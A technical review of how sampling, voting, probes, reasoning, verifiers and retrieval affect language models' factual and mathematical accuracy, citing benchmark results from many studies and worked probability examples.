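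The scorer was a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes as input a model's hidden state (the numbers it computes internally while processing text). From the hidden state for a question and a candidate answer, the probe estimates the probability that the answer is correct. The researchers trained it on separate questions, mostly ones that the model could answer, and paired each right answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. Because of this pairing, the probe couldn't succeed just by separating easy questions from hard ones.

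On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. The researchers then added the reference answer to the candidates wherever it was missing. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. The table gives the accuracy of different ways of choosing an answer, averaged over the three models.

| How the system chooses | Accuracy, % | Change relative to greedy decoding |
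|---|---|---|
| One sample at random | 13.3 | −37% |
| Greedy decoding | 21.2 | |
| Majority vote | 22.0 | +4% |
| Sample with the highest model probability | 22.3 | +5% |
| Probe | 23.7 | +12% |
| Probe, with the reference answer added if missing | 32.0 | +53% |
| Perfect scorer | 44.3 | +109% |

The two probe rows differ only in their candidates, so the gap of about 8 points between them measures failures to generate the right answer, which the probe would have picked if the model had produced it. This gap is the further 40% relative gain that selection could not reach. The 21 points between the probe and the perfect scorer measure failures to select, where the samples contained a correct answer but the probe scored a wrong one higher. Gemma had the most to gain from a better scorer. Its samples included a correct answer on 49.8% of questions, but the probe picked one on only 23.7%. Some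 of those samples were probably correct by chance, since 1,000 tries will produce many correct answers that way.

On the remaining questions, a little under half, the models never produced the right answer and the probe didn't identify it either. The experiment gives no evidence that the models knew those answers.

A question about a bus, the Volvo B58, shows both problems. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012, so a majority vote would return "BMW". The reference answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in 1,000 samples. The probe scored "Volvo Buses" highest, at 0.465, followed by "Volvo" at 0.080 and "BMW Group" at 0.065. Using the probe to choose among the samples would therefore give "Volvo", an acceptable answer, narrowly ahead of "BMW Group".

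If each sample has a 0.3% chance of giving the correct answer, there is a 5% chance that the answer won't appear in 1,000 samples. So for most of the questions with no correct sample, the chance per sample was probably below 0.3%, and finding the answer could take thousands or millions of samples.

### How much the probe proves

Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge when a scorer that reads its internal states ranks answers better than any score based on its output probabilities. By their measure, the internal scorer beat the best output-based score by 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. That output-based score was the probability the model gave to "True" when shown a candidate answer and asked whether it was correct.

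Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most of what probes find is already in the output probabilities. They prompted a model with 0.6 billion parameters to judge whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did not, but the model output "yes" every time. A probe ranked a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one 96% of the time, and the gap between the model's logits for "yes" and "no" did so 89% of the time. The logits ranked the conclusions well, but the threshold for "yes" was in the wrong place, and moving it raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The probe's advantage over the logits shrank from 7.6 points in this model to 0.8 in one with 8 billion parameters.

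*Inside-Out* compares rankings, so a misplaced threshold can't explain its results. A second finding by Villuri and colleagues is more worrying. When models wrote out their own conclusions, ten surface features of the text, such as length and format, predicted correctness about as well as a probe did, or better. Short names offer fewer such clues, but the reference answers came from a database and the wrong candidates from the model, so the two may have differed in style. Luck may also have played some part. The 9% is about one in six of the questions with no correct sample, and a random ranking would do that well if each question had only five wrong candidates. With 1,000 samples, most questions presumably had many more.

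The 9% may therefore overstate the models' knowledge. But the limit on selection doesn't depend on the probe, because on 56% of the questions even a perfect scorer would have found no correct answer among the samples.

### Voting and longer reasoning

Voting does little for factual recall in more capable models too, though it can help a system abstain when it is unsure. Zhao and colleagues, who proved that extra computation can't supply a fact the model never learned, sampled five models up to 15 times per question and took the majority answer. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult short factual questions, voting raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy by about one point and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by four. The share of wrong answers fell by more than accuracy rose, dropping eight points for GPT-5 mini, mainly because "I don't know" won the vote more often. When voting removed one of GPT-5 mini's errors on SimpleQA,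 it replaced the error with an abstention 74% of the time and with the right answer 26% of the time. Abstentions probably win because they all count as the same answer, while an unsure model's guesses vary.

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) compared voting with two alternatives, using three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Voting over 32 samples gave only marginal gains, and going from 8 samples to 64 made no meaningful difference. We should expect this for answers of a word or two, because greedy decoding usually finds the model's most probable answer and voting converges on the same one. The first alternative, asking the model to reason step by step before answering, helped more than voting, but unevenly.

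A model that reasons before answering still produces only one sample, so reasoning isn't a form of selection. The reasoning works more like a passage that the model writes for itself, which changes the probabilities of the final answer. Zhao and colleagues varied how much 14 models reasoned, without access to outside sources, on SimpleQA and two other benchmarks: FACTS Parametric, which reflects what people commonly search for, and FRAMES, whose questions combine several facts. More reasoning improved most models' accuracy little or not at all. Accuracy barely changed on any benchmark when o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens. GPT-5 gained a few points on FRAMES when its reasoning effort went from low to medium, but did not improve further at higher effort.

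With more reasoning, wrong answers often became more common. On SimpleQA their share rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. In gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer when it reasoned less. In one case it first suggested that a researcher had "maybe" received an honour in 2005, then made up supporting details and gave the wrong year with fair confidence. Grok-3 mini and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 instead made fewer errors with more reasoning, but mostly because they abstained more.

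Even so, some reasoning is much better than none. GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 20.1% with almost no reasoning to 41.4% with fewer than 500 reasoning tokens on average. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) drew up to 100 samples per question from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised coverage in all three models, and the gain often grew with the number of samples. Reasoning therefore produced answers that the same model would seldom give without it.

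Part of the benefit comes from the extra computation alone. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on a corrected version of SimpleQA was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% with reasoning off. The filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens and then began to hurt, which fits the flat accuracy that Zhao and colleagues saw as reasoning grew longer. Most of the remaining benefit comes from related facts that the model recalls while reasoning. The researchers extracted these facts, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning off. This recovered most of the gain in coverage. In effect, the model had retrieved a passage from its own weights, though some of that passage could be false.

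### Reinforcement learning as a check on what was there

Yang and colleagues' second alternative was reinforcement learning, which changes the weights. The trained model is therefore no longer frozen, but it gives some idea of what the frozen model already contained. They rewarded each model for correct answers given without reasoning, and removed every test question about a fact that also appeared in the training questions. Accuracy rose by an average of about 27% in relative terms, far more than with voting or step-by-step reasoning. On Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B went from 30.2% to 46.4%.

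Most of this gain came from answers that the original models could already produce, but rarely. One or two samples from a trained model had about the same coverage as 16 to 32 from the original, and at 256 samples the difference had almost disappeared. The trained model also correctly answered 6% to 13% of the questions for which the original had given no correct answer in 128 samples. This supports the main claim of *Inside-Out* without relying on a probe.

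The size of the gain is less certain. The researchers had both their automatic grader and people grade 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The grader accepted 45 and 59, while people accepted 56 and 64. The samples are small, but they suggest that part of the measured gain came from answers becoming easier to grade. Training also had almost no effect on SimpleQA, where the original models were right only about 4% to 5% of the time, so there were few correct answers to reward.

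### Why coverage keeps rising while voting levels off

With more samples, voting settles on each question's most common answer, while coverage keeps rising. Coverage is the share of questions with at least one correct sample. Bay and Yearick also show how slowly it can rise on a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions. If the questions' success rates follow a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1), the share of questions with no correct sample after $n$ samples falls roughly as $n^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha=0.5$, halving that share takes four times as many samples. When $\alpha$ is small, there are many questions the model almost never gets right.

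Measurements on published samples track coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, and voting accuracy as the number of samples grows. With 10,000 samples per problem on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3 8B solved every problem at least once, but voting accuracy levelled off at 87%. On the harder MATH-500, a one-billion-parameter Llama model reached 88% coverage with 256 samples per problem, while voting accuracy stopped improving after 64 samples, at about 45%.

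The model gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20% of the MATH-500 problems, but voting got 45% right because wrong answers to a calculation tend to differ from one another. A correct answer with a probability of 0.30 easily beats ten different mistakes at 0.07 each, but it loses to a single mistake that is more common, such as BMW in the question about the bus.

Bay and Yearick's other limit, the correlation ceiling, concerns how precisely such experiments measure average accuracy. Repeated samples on one problem share its difficulty, so $n$ of them are worth only

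$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

samples on separate problems, where $\rho$ is the correlation between two attempts at the same problem. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, $\rho$ was 0.47, which makes 10,000 samples worth about two. To estimate a model's average accuracy, researchers should therefore add questions instead of samples.

### Tasks with a sound checker

A checker is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer. A system with a sound checker can return any sample that passes, so coverage becomes accuracy, and accuracy keeps rising with more samples. Formal proof is the clearest case. The model in *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) writes complete proofs and submits each one to Lean, a program that checks every step. A proof counts only if it has no gaps and contains the target statement word for word, so the model can't pass by proving something easier. On a benchmark of university competition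 problems, the model solved 59 with 64 samples per problem and 93 with 2,048, or about seven more for every doubling. On an easier benchmark, a version with 4 billion parameters solved 89.8% of problems with 2,048 samples each, while a rival with 671 billion parameters had solved 88.9% with 8,192.

A checker can sometimes help more by guiding revision than by selecting among samples. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026) reports that every model it tested did better by revising its proofs in response to feedback than by making the same number of independent attempts, up to 32. Unlike selection, revision adds text to the input, so it can change the probabilities of later attempts.

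A system can check code almost as reliably as a formal proof, by running each candidate program against tests. But a wrong program can pass every test in a finite set, so coverage measured by tests may overstate how many programs are right.

Competition mathematics without formal proofs lies between proof and recall. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) gave 150 problems to three open reasoning models and drew 16 answers to each. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one answer was right 87.7% of the time. So when the vote was wrong, the samples contained the right answer 43% of the time. The equivalent figure for *Inside-Out* is about 29%, even with 1,000 samples, though the models and questions are too different for an exact comparison.

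Ma and Zhang then tried to correct the votes. Sampling eight more reasoned answers from the same model almost never changed the result. Having the model write eight programs to compute the answer worked better. Replacing the voted answer only when at least six programs agreed on another one corrected about 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. Running a program can catch mistakes that more reasoning of the same kind repeats, but it can also give a wrong answer if the program solves the wrong problem. Adding a more accurate model also corrected errors, but was not clearly better than using that model alone.

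Closed-book recall has no equivalent of Lean, which can check a formal proof using only the proof itself. The answer "Volvo Buses" contains no evidence about who built the bus, so a scorer can recognise the right name only if it already has that fact or can look it up.

### From small models to larger ones

Gekhman and colleagues used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters because their method needs a lot of computation. Later studies suggest that larger models store far more facts but still have trouble producing them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the article's text up to that point. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. When asked ordinary questions, they still failed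 to recall 26% to 34% of them without reasoning and 11% to 12% with it.

These failures are milder than those in *Inside-Out*. To count as knowing a fact, a model had to be right more than half the time on each of four questions about it, two of which asked for the fact in reverse. A model that was right 40% of the time would fail that test, yet ten samples from it would almost certainly include the right answer. Selecting among samples may therefore recover many of these facts.

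Other results also suggest that the gap narrows in stronger models. In *Thinking to Recall*, reasoning helped the more capable models least, which suggests that they can already recall more of what they know without it. But the gap doesn't disappear with size. Yang and colleagues' training raised a 72-billion-parameter model from 34.6% to 49.6% on Natural Questions, about as many points as the small models gained. The gap also depends on more than size. In *Inside-Out*, the probe's advantage was four times as large for Gemma as for Llama, though the two models are about the same size.

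None of these studies of larger models drew 1,000 samples per question and then added the missing answer, so they have no figure comparable to the 9%. That figure also comes from only one wording of each question. Calderon and colleagues suggest that a model may often be able to express apparently hidden knowledge in the right context. Some of the answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples might therefore have appeared quickly with a different prompt.

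## Experiments that apply retrieval and selection to the same model

Closed-book sampling often fails because no sample contains the right answer, and retrieval can supply that answer. But a model with the right passage in its prompt may still misread it or reason badly from it, and another sample may avoid the mistake. If retrieval and selection correct different errors, using both should beat using either alone. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier* (Fang, Voice and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B.

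### Each method alone and both together

The text store held about 1.2 trillion tokens of filtered web pages, Wikipedia, scientific papers and collections of mathematics, all from public training data for language models. For each question, an encoder fetched the 100 closest documents. A second model, called a reranker, then scored each document against the question, and the best ones went into the prompt. For selection, the researchers sampled several answers and took a majority vote. The language model reasoned step by step in every condition. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects), MATH-500, GPQA (very hard multiple-choice science questions) and SimpleQA.

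| Method | MMLU | MATH-500 | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 71.6 | 48.7 | 30.6 | 1.5 |
| Self-consistency | 75.3 | 55.9 | 31.4 | not scored |
| Retrieval | 76.6 | 56.7 | 33.2 | 65.7 |
| Retrieval with reranking | 77.7 | 56.8 | 34.8 | 74.0 |
| Reranked retrieval and self-consistency | 81.0 | 64.3 | 36.1 | not scored |
| The same, with documents varied across samples | 82.1 | 64.4 | 36.8 | not scored |

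The gain from using both methods is close to the sum of their separate gains. On MMLU, self-consistency alone added 3.7 points, reranked retrieval alone added 6.1, and the two together added 9.4. On MATH-500 the figures were 7.2, 8.1 and 15.6. Self-consistency removed a slightly larger share of the errors when the model also had documents. The share rose from 13% to 15% on MMLU and from 14% to 17% on MATH-500. This is probably because a majority vote helps only where the right answer is already the most common one, and retrieval makes it the most common one on more questions.

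On MMLU, retrieval and voting both helped in every group of subjects, and both helped more in science and mathematics than in the humanities. The gains did not divide into retrieval for facts and voting for reasoning. The physics questions in GPQA were an exception. Voting left accuracy at about 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while reranked retrieval raised it to 36%.

The difference between the methods is largest on SimpleQA. Fang and colleagues did not score self-consistency on it, saying that voting does not help on a pure test of facts. Under the N-fold limit, a system choosing among closed-book answers would need at least 50 samples per question to raise average accuracy from 1.5% to retrieval's 74%, even with a perfect scorer. The real number would be much higher, since a few easy questions probably account for most of the 1.5%.

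The result of retrieval depends just as much on what the text store contains. With only Wikipedia to search, the model scored 59.1% on SimpleQA using one version of the site from June 2025 and 69.0% using another. The better version came from software that kept more of the tables and information boxes, which public copies often lose. Adding the non-Wikipedia pages that SimpleQA lists as sources for its answers raised accuracy to 85.2%.

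#### A benchmark where voting did better

*KnowledgeBerg* (Zhang, Meng et al., 2026) compared the two methods on 11 open models and found the opposite ranking. Its multiple-choice questions require a model to recall a complete set, such as the 88 official constellations, and then sort, count or compare its members. Voting over 16 samples beat the best form of retrieval for every model, though usually by only about half a point. The study did not combine the two methods.

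A further experiment suggests why retrieval helped so little. When the researchers put the complete, correct list in the prompt, average accuracy rose only from 31.9% to 33.9%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning without the list gave 34.1%. Using both gave 46.8%, a gain more than three times the two separate gains combined. A model that answers without reasoning first apparently benefits little from a long list, even an accurate one. Fang and colleagues had their model reason in every condition, which may partly explain why retrieval did better in their experiments.

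#### Whether the documents contained the test questions

Some of retrieval's gain could come from documents that contain the test questions and their answers. Fang and colleagues found 14.1% of the MMLU questions and 32.0% of the MATH-500 questions in their text store. To measure the effect, they removed every document that shared a run of 16 tokens with an MMLU question or 26 tokens with a MATH-500 question. Retrieval's gain hardly changed on MMLU and shrank on MATH-500, though it remained substantial there.

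They ran this check on five of their own models, with 6.4 to 77.8 billion parameters, but not on Llama, so the Llama scores for retrieval on MATH-500 are probably somewhat too high. A filter for exact matches also misses reworded questions. They left SimpleQA out of the check because a useful document there will contain the fact in question.

Retrieval helped the five models even though it searched the same collections they had been trained on. The smallest model's MMLU score rose from 48.7% to 60.6% and the largest model's from 76.3% to 81.9%. Restricting the search to about as much text as each model was trained on gave similar MMLU results. A model may therefore benefit from having a text in the prompt even if it was trained on that text, although larger models benefit less.

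### GopherCite: choosing among answers with quotes

Fang and colleagues chose answers by a vote among the model's samples. A trained scorer can do more than count votes, especially if each answer comes with evidence to check. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system, DeepMind's GopherCite. The researchers first fine-tuned Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, to write an answer followed by a supporting quote. They used only 60 training steps to keep the model close to the original and its outputs varied. The weights then stayed fixed while the system sampled answers and selected among them.

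GopherCite sends the user's question to Google Search unchanged and keeps the top few pages. It samples up to 64 answers, cycling through the pages and showing the model one at a time. While the model writes its quote, the sampler allows only wording that appears on the page, so the quote is always exact. A seven-billion-parameter reward model then scores every answer, and the user gets the highest-scoring one.

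Menick and colleagues trained the reward model on about 33,000 pairs of answers. They gave it the question, the answer and the quote, but not the page, so that it would have the same information as the people whose judgments it learned to predict. It can learn whether a quote seems to support an answer, but it can't detect when the next paragraph of the page retracts the claim.

People judged whether each answer was plausible (a reasonable reply to the question) and supported (the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true). The test used 115 items from Natural Questions that did not overlap with the training data. A single answer was both plausible and supported 50.4% of the time (90% interval about ±8 points), and the best of 64 answers was both 80.0% of the time (about ±6 points). The dataset's own answers, shown with the paragraphs that people had picked out as evidence,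 scored 83.5%.

Both conditions used the same search results, so the gain came from selection and not from a better search. But the 64 samples were not all based on the same page, so the reward model chose a page whenever it chose an answer. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of choosing a better page from the benefit of choosing a better answer based on the same page.

On ELI5, a set of questions asking for explanations, choosing among 64 samples raised the share from 36.4% to 57.9%. A version trained further with reinforcement learning reached 66.9% with 16 samples. With this version, the share of plausible answers fell as the number of samples grew, which looks like mild over-optimisation. On Natural Questions, it scored higher than the simpler model when each gave a single answer, but lower when the system chose among 64. Menick and colleagues suggest that the extra training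 made the samples less varied, leaving less to choose from.

#### Declining to answer

GopherCite can also reply "I don't know" when its highest-scoring candidate falls below a fixed threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer but better answers. With the threshold set so that the system attempted 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its answers on Natural Questions and more than 80% on ELI5 were plausible and supported. Using the reward model's score worked better than using the probability that the language model assigned to its own answer.

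Voting is a less direct way to check whether the text supports an answer than using a scorer that compares the answer with the quote. If all the samples misread a page in the same way, they will agree, but the scorer may still give them all a low score.

#### Supported answers that were false

Selecting for supported answers did not make the system more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. With 16 samples, 59.3% of GopherCite's answers were plausible and supported, but only 22.2% were both true and informative. Gopher, with a simple prompt and no search, scored 21.2% on that second measure. The share of true answers, informative or not, was lower for GopherCite (22.4%) than for Gopher (31.0%). Part of this difference is presumably because GopherCite always answers the question, and evasive replies count as true.

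GopherCite answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and quoted the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them, and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters accepted both answers as supported. Menick and colleagues point out that a true answer may have nothing to quote, because few people write pages explaining that Red Bull doesn't make wings grow. A scorer that rewards quotes can therefore rate a false answer with a source above a true answer without one. Drawing more samples would probably not help, since the samples would include more false but well-sourced answers. A supporting quote also doesn't prove that the model based its answer on that quote, a problem that later audits of citations examine.

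On the same benchmark, Nakano and colleagues found that WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. They attribute its improvement over GPT-3 to Bing's filtering and to their instructions to prefer reliable sources.

### One retrieval for all samples, or one for each

The invented question shows why it matters whether the samples share their documents. As before, a search finds a passage stating the correct answer, A, 80% of the time. The model answers A with probability 0.95 if the search finds the passage, and with its base probability of 0.02 if it doesn't. The system draws four answers, and a perfect scorer picks A if any of them is A.

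If the system searches once and all four samples read the result, the probability of returning A is

$$0.8\,(1-0.05^4)+0.2\,(1-0.98^4)\approx0.816.$$

If each sample gets a fresh, independent search, every draw has a probability of 0.764 of being A, and the result is

$$1-(1-0.764)^4\approx0.997.$$

A single sample gives A with probability 0.764 in both designs, so the whole difference between them comes from whether searches fail together. When the shared search succeeds, one sample is nearly always enough, but when it fails, all four samples come from the base distribution, where A is rare. Four separate searches all fail only 0.16% of the time. A system that searched once would need 207 samples to match four samples that each have their own search.

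Samples that share a retrieval are correlated. In this example the correlation is 0.77, so the four samples are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, by the formula that Bay and Yearick use for correlated samples.

Real searches are seldom independent. If the right document is missing from the index, no number of searches will find it. Suppose missing documents account for half of the failures and the other half are independent. Four separate searches then return A with probability 0.91, which is well above 0.816 but no longer close to certain.

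#### More searches also find more false passages

Separate searches can produce more wrong answers than a shared search if the scorer is bad. Suppose that every failed search returns the false passage naming D, the answer with a base probability of one in a million, and that the scorer ranks D above every other answer. The system then returns D 20% of the time with one shared search and 57% of the time with four separate searches, because a single bad result among the four is enough.

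Majority voting has the opposite effect. With five samples and one shared search, D wins an outright majority 20% of the time and A wins one 80% of the time. With five separate searches, D's figure falls to 5% and A's rises to 91%. Voting therefore helps a system that varies its documents if most searches go well, and a scorer helps if it can recognise a bad passage. The voting calculation assumes that false passages turn up independently, so a false page that ranks high in every search can still win the vote.

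#### What varied documents have added in practice

To vary the documents, Fang and colleagues chose ones that were relevant but unlike those already chosen (maximal marginal relevance) and gave each sample a random subset of them (bagging). Together these steps added 1.1 points on MMLU, 0.7 on GPQA and 0.1 on MATH-500. These gains are much smaller than the one in the invented example, probably because each prompt already contained several documents, so one bad document did less damage.

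The result for MATH-500 also depended on which model selected the answer. The same answer can be written in many forms, so counting identical answers doesn't work. Instead, Llama read its own samples and picked the most consistent one. When GPT-4.1 mini made the selection, varying the documents raised accuracy from 69.7% to 71.8%. The varied documents had apparently produced better candidates that Llama failed to pick. However, GPT-4.1 mini is also much better at mathematics, so it may have recognised correct solutions instead of judging consistency.

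Yin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report far larger gains in *Efficient Test-Time Retrieval Augmented Generation*. For each sample on a factual question, the model reads the top-ranked document and a different lower-ranked one. The system generates only the beginning of each answer and picks the one most similar to the others. This also selects the documents, because the model then writes a full answer from the ones used for that sample. On TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B scored 34.5% alone, 43.4% with ordinary retrieval and 59.0% with this method. On the rarer facts in PopQA, it scored 15.2%, 39.5% and 51.5%.

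It is hard to know how much of this came from varying the documents, because Yin and colleagues did not test a vote among samples that all read the same documents. *Joint Constraint Aggregation for Qualifier-Sensitive Retrieval-Augmented QA* (2026) includes a test close to this on a set of ambiguous questions, where the samples shared their retrieved candidates and differed only in the order of those candidates. Voting added 1.0 point, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 2.4. But the median number of samples was two, and two votes can only agree or tie, so the result is weak evidence about votes among more samples.

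We have better evidence on how different the documents should be. When Yin and colleagues left out the top-ranked document and gave each sample only a lower-ranked one, voting no longer improved on ordinary retrieval. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) reports a similar pattern for best-of-N when each sample's prompt includes different extra text. Text unrelated to the question made individual answers worse, while text that only rephrased the question left the samples too alike. The gains were largest when the text contained distinct ideas relevant to the task. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), however, found no benefit from assigning different reasoning strategies to the voters in competition mathematics, so varying the prompts does not always make the errors differ in useful ways.

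Agreement among samples can also help rank documents. Fang and colleagues ran the model several times on each document and kept the answer from the document whose samples agreed most. This gave 77.6% on MMLU, compared with 73.7% when the model read only the reranker's top document. This method takes many more runs of the model, and a document that states a falsehood clearly would presumably produce strong agreement too.

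### Evidence that reaches only the scorer

A system can also show the evidence only to the scorer, which limits both the harm from a false document and the help from a true one. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested such a design on questions about medical images.

A model with 30 billion parameters wrote 16 answers to each question, and those answers stayed fixed. The system broke them down into claims, such as the type of scan or the part of the body shown, and recorded which answers asserted, denied or did not mention each claim. A larger model, with 235 billion parameters, could then check a claim against the image or judge a complete answer, which used more of a limited budget. The system started from the vote counts and chose the checks that seemed most likely to change which answer won.

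Checking individual claims can be efficient because one check can rule out many answers. Suppose there are 64 candidates, one for every combination of six yes-or-no claims, and exactly one is right. Six accurate checks, one per claim, identify it. Checking complete candidates one at a time would take about 60 checks for a 95% chance of finding it. Real answers rarely cover every combination, and real checks are sometimes wrong.

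The measured gains were small. With the full budget, accuracy was 0.26 to 0.58 percentage points higher than with a majority vote on the four datasets, and the 95% interval excluded zero on only two. On PMC-VQA, a set of figures from medical papers, the checks corrected 240 answers out of 10,000 and made 182 correct answers wrong. Choosing the checks carefully was clearly better than choosing them at random on only one dataset, where the random policy had a narrower range of checks to choose from.

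In Zhang, Fang and colleagues' results for MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 expert-level questions, the majority vote was wrong on 1,333 questions. On 706 of these, none of the 16 candidate answers was right, so no scorer could have helped. The other 627 had a right candidate, but the system chose it on only 20, and it replaced 12 of the vote's right answers with wrong ones. Missing answers therefore explain a little over half of the failures, and weak evidence explains nearly all the rest.

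The evidence was weak because the larger model's checks barely separated right answers from wrong ones. When it confirmed a claim after looking at the whole image, answers asserting that claim were at most 8 percentage points more likely to be right than answers the check contradicted. For judgments of complete answers, the difference was 22 to 43 points. These figures may be too favourable, because the researchers estimated them from the same questions they used to test the system.

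These checks also differ from retrieval because they added only a second, stronger model's reading of an image that the answering model already had. A retrieved document could give the scorer a fact that was not in the input. The small gains on medical images are therefore a poor guide to how much a good document would help a scorer. However, the 706 questions with no right candidate would still have been answered wrong, whatever document the scorer received.

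## Experiments that reweight each token using retrieved text

A system can use retrieved text to adjust a frozen model's next-token probabilities at every step of the answer. The text doesn't have to go into the prompt or to a scorer. Some of these methods do also put it in the prompt, but they adjust the resulting probabilities before sampling. The system writes only one answer, so there is no selection among samples.

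### Mixing in the next words of similar texts

The nearest-neighbour language model, which Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Generalization through Memorization*, retrieves single tokens instead of passages. To build its store, they ran a frozen model once over a text collection. At each position they saved the vector that the model computed from the preceding text, along with the token that came next. When the system writes, it computes the same kind of vector for the text so far and finds the $k$ nearest stored vectors. Each neighbour votes for its saved token, with a weight that falls exponentially with distance. Rescaled to sum to one, the votes form a distribution $p_{\mathrm{kNN}}$, which the system mixes with the model's own:

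$$p(y\mid x)=\lambda\,p_{\mathrm{kNN}}(y\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\mathrm{LM}}(y\mid x).$$

Here $x$ is the text so far and $y$ is the next token. Biau and Boyer's gate uses the same kind of mixture but sets $\lambda$ separately for each question.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the model gives *red* a probability of 0.9 and *blue* 0.1. The search finds two neighbours at distance 1 that were followed by *blue*, and one at distance 2 that was followed by *red*. Their weights are $e^{-1}$, $e^{-1}$ and $e^{-2}$, so $p_{\mathrm{kNN}}$ gives *blue* 0.84. With $\lambda=0.25$, the final probability of *blue* is 0.29, and with $\lambda=0.65$ it is 0.58. Khandelwal and colleagues found that $\lambda=0.25$ worked best on text like the model's training data, and $\lambda=0.65$ on a different kind of text.

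The mixture also limits the effect of retrieval, because no token's probability can rise by more than $\lambda$. If answer D in the invented question were a single token and $\lambda=0.25$, false neighbours could raise its probability from one in a million to at most 0.25, whereas this limit doesn't apply to a false passage in the prompt.

Khandelwal and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives real text a higher probability. On Wikipedia articles, a store built only from the model's own training data lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12. In another test, a model trained on 100 million tokens had a perplexity of 19.59. Training on 3 billion tokens instead lowered it to 15.17, but giving the first model a store of those 3 billion tokens lowered it to 13.73. Retrieval can therefore lower perplexity substantially without adding anything to the prompt. The gains were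 largest for rare patterns such as names and facts, though perplexity doesn't measure how many questions a model would answer correctly.

The main drawback is that every token requires a search through the whole store. To avoid this, *Memory Decoder* (2025) replaces the search with a small trained module.

### Amplifying the difference a passage makes

Context-aware decoding does put the passage in the prompt, and then exaggerates its effect. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) describe the method in *Trusting Your Evidence*. At each step the system runs the model twice on the answer so far, once with the passage and once without. Writing $p_d$ and $p_0$ for the two next-token distributions, it samples from

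$$q(y)\propto p_d(y)\left(\frac{p_d(y)}{p_0(y)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

This is tilting applied token by token, where a token's score is the log of the ratio in brackets. Setting $\alpha$ to zero gives ordinary RAG.

In the earlier example, suppose a passage changes the probabilities of *red* and *blue* from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4. With $\alpha=1$, the weights are $0.6^2/0.9=0.4$ for *red* and $0.4^2/0.1=1.6$ for *blue*, so the probability of *blue* becomes 0.8. The passage multiplied the odds of *blue* by six, and context-aware decoding multiplied them by six again. In general, the method counts the passage's evidence $1+\alpha$ times.

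Shi and colleagues designed context-aware decoding for models that ignored their input. In their example, LLaMA was given a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and still output that the country had won two. Context-aware decoding raised LLaMA-30B's accuracy on Natural Questions from 23.8% to 34.0%. On a version of the dataset with false names swapped into the passages, it raised the share of answers that matched the false name from 9.6% to 37.7%. The researchers count both as improvements because the model's answers became more faithful to the passage, but the second also means that more answers are false.

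Models trained to follow instructions had less room to improve. For FLAN-T5 with 11 billion parameters, agreement with the false names rose only from 73.0% to 77.1%, and accuracy on the original passages fell from 85.5% to 82.5%. Current models usually repeat a false sentence in the prompt even without reweighting, so they rarely need it.

Amplification is most dangerous when a false passage has only a small effect without it. Suppose a passage raises the probability of D from one in a million to 0.05 and lowers every other answer's in proportion. Ordinary RAG would still give a different answer 95% of the time. If each answer is one token, context-aware decoding raises D's probability to 0.92 with $\alpha=0.5$ and above 0.999 with $\alpha=1$. The increase is this large because the method amplifies the ratio between D's probability with the passage and without it, which is 50,000 here because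 D was so unlikely without the passage.

#### Passages that should have changed nothing

A true passage can cause errors in the same way. In an example from *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026), a model was asked who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. It answered Michael Gambon both without a passage and with one that named him. With context-aware decoding, it answered Richard Harris, the first actor. When an answer is already likely without the passage, the passage can raise its probability only slightly, so the ratio favours other answers.

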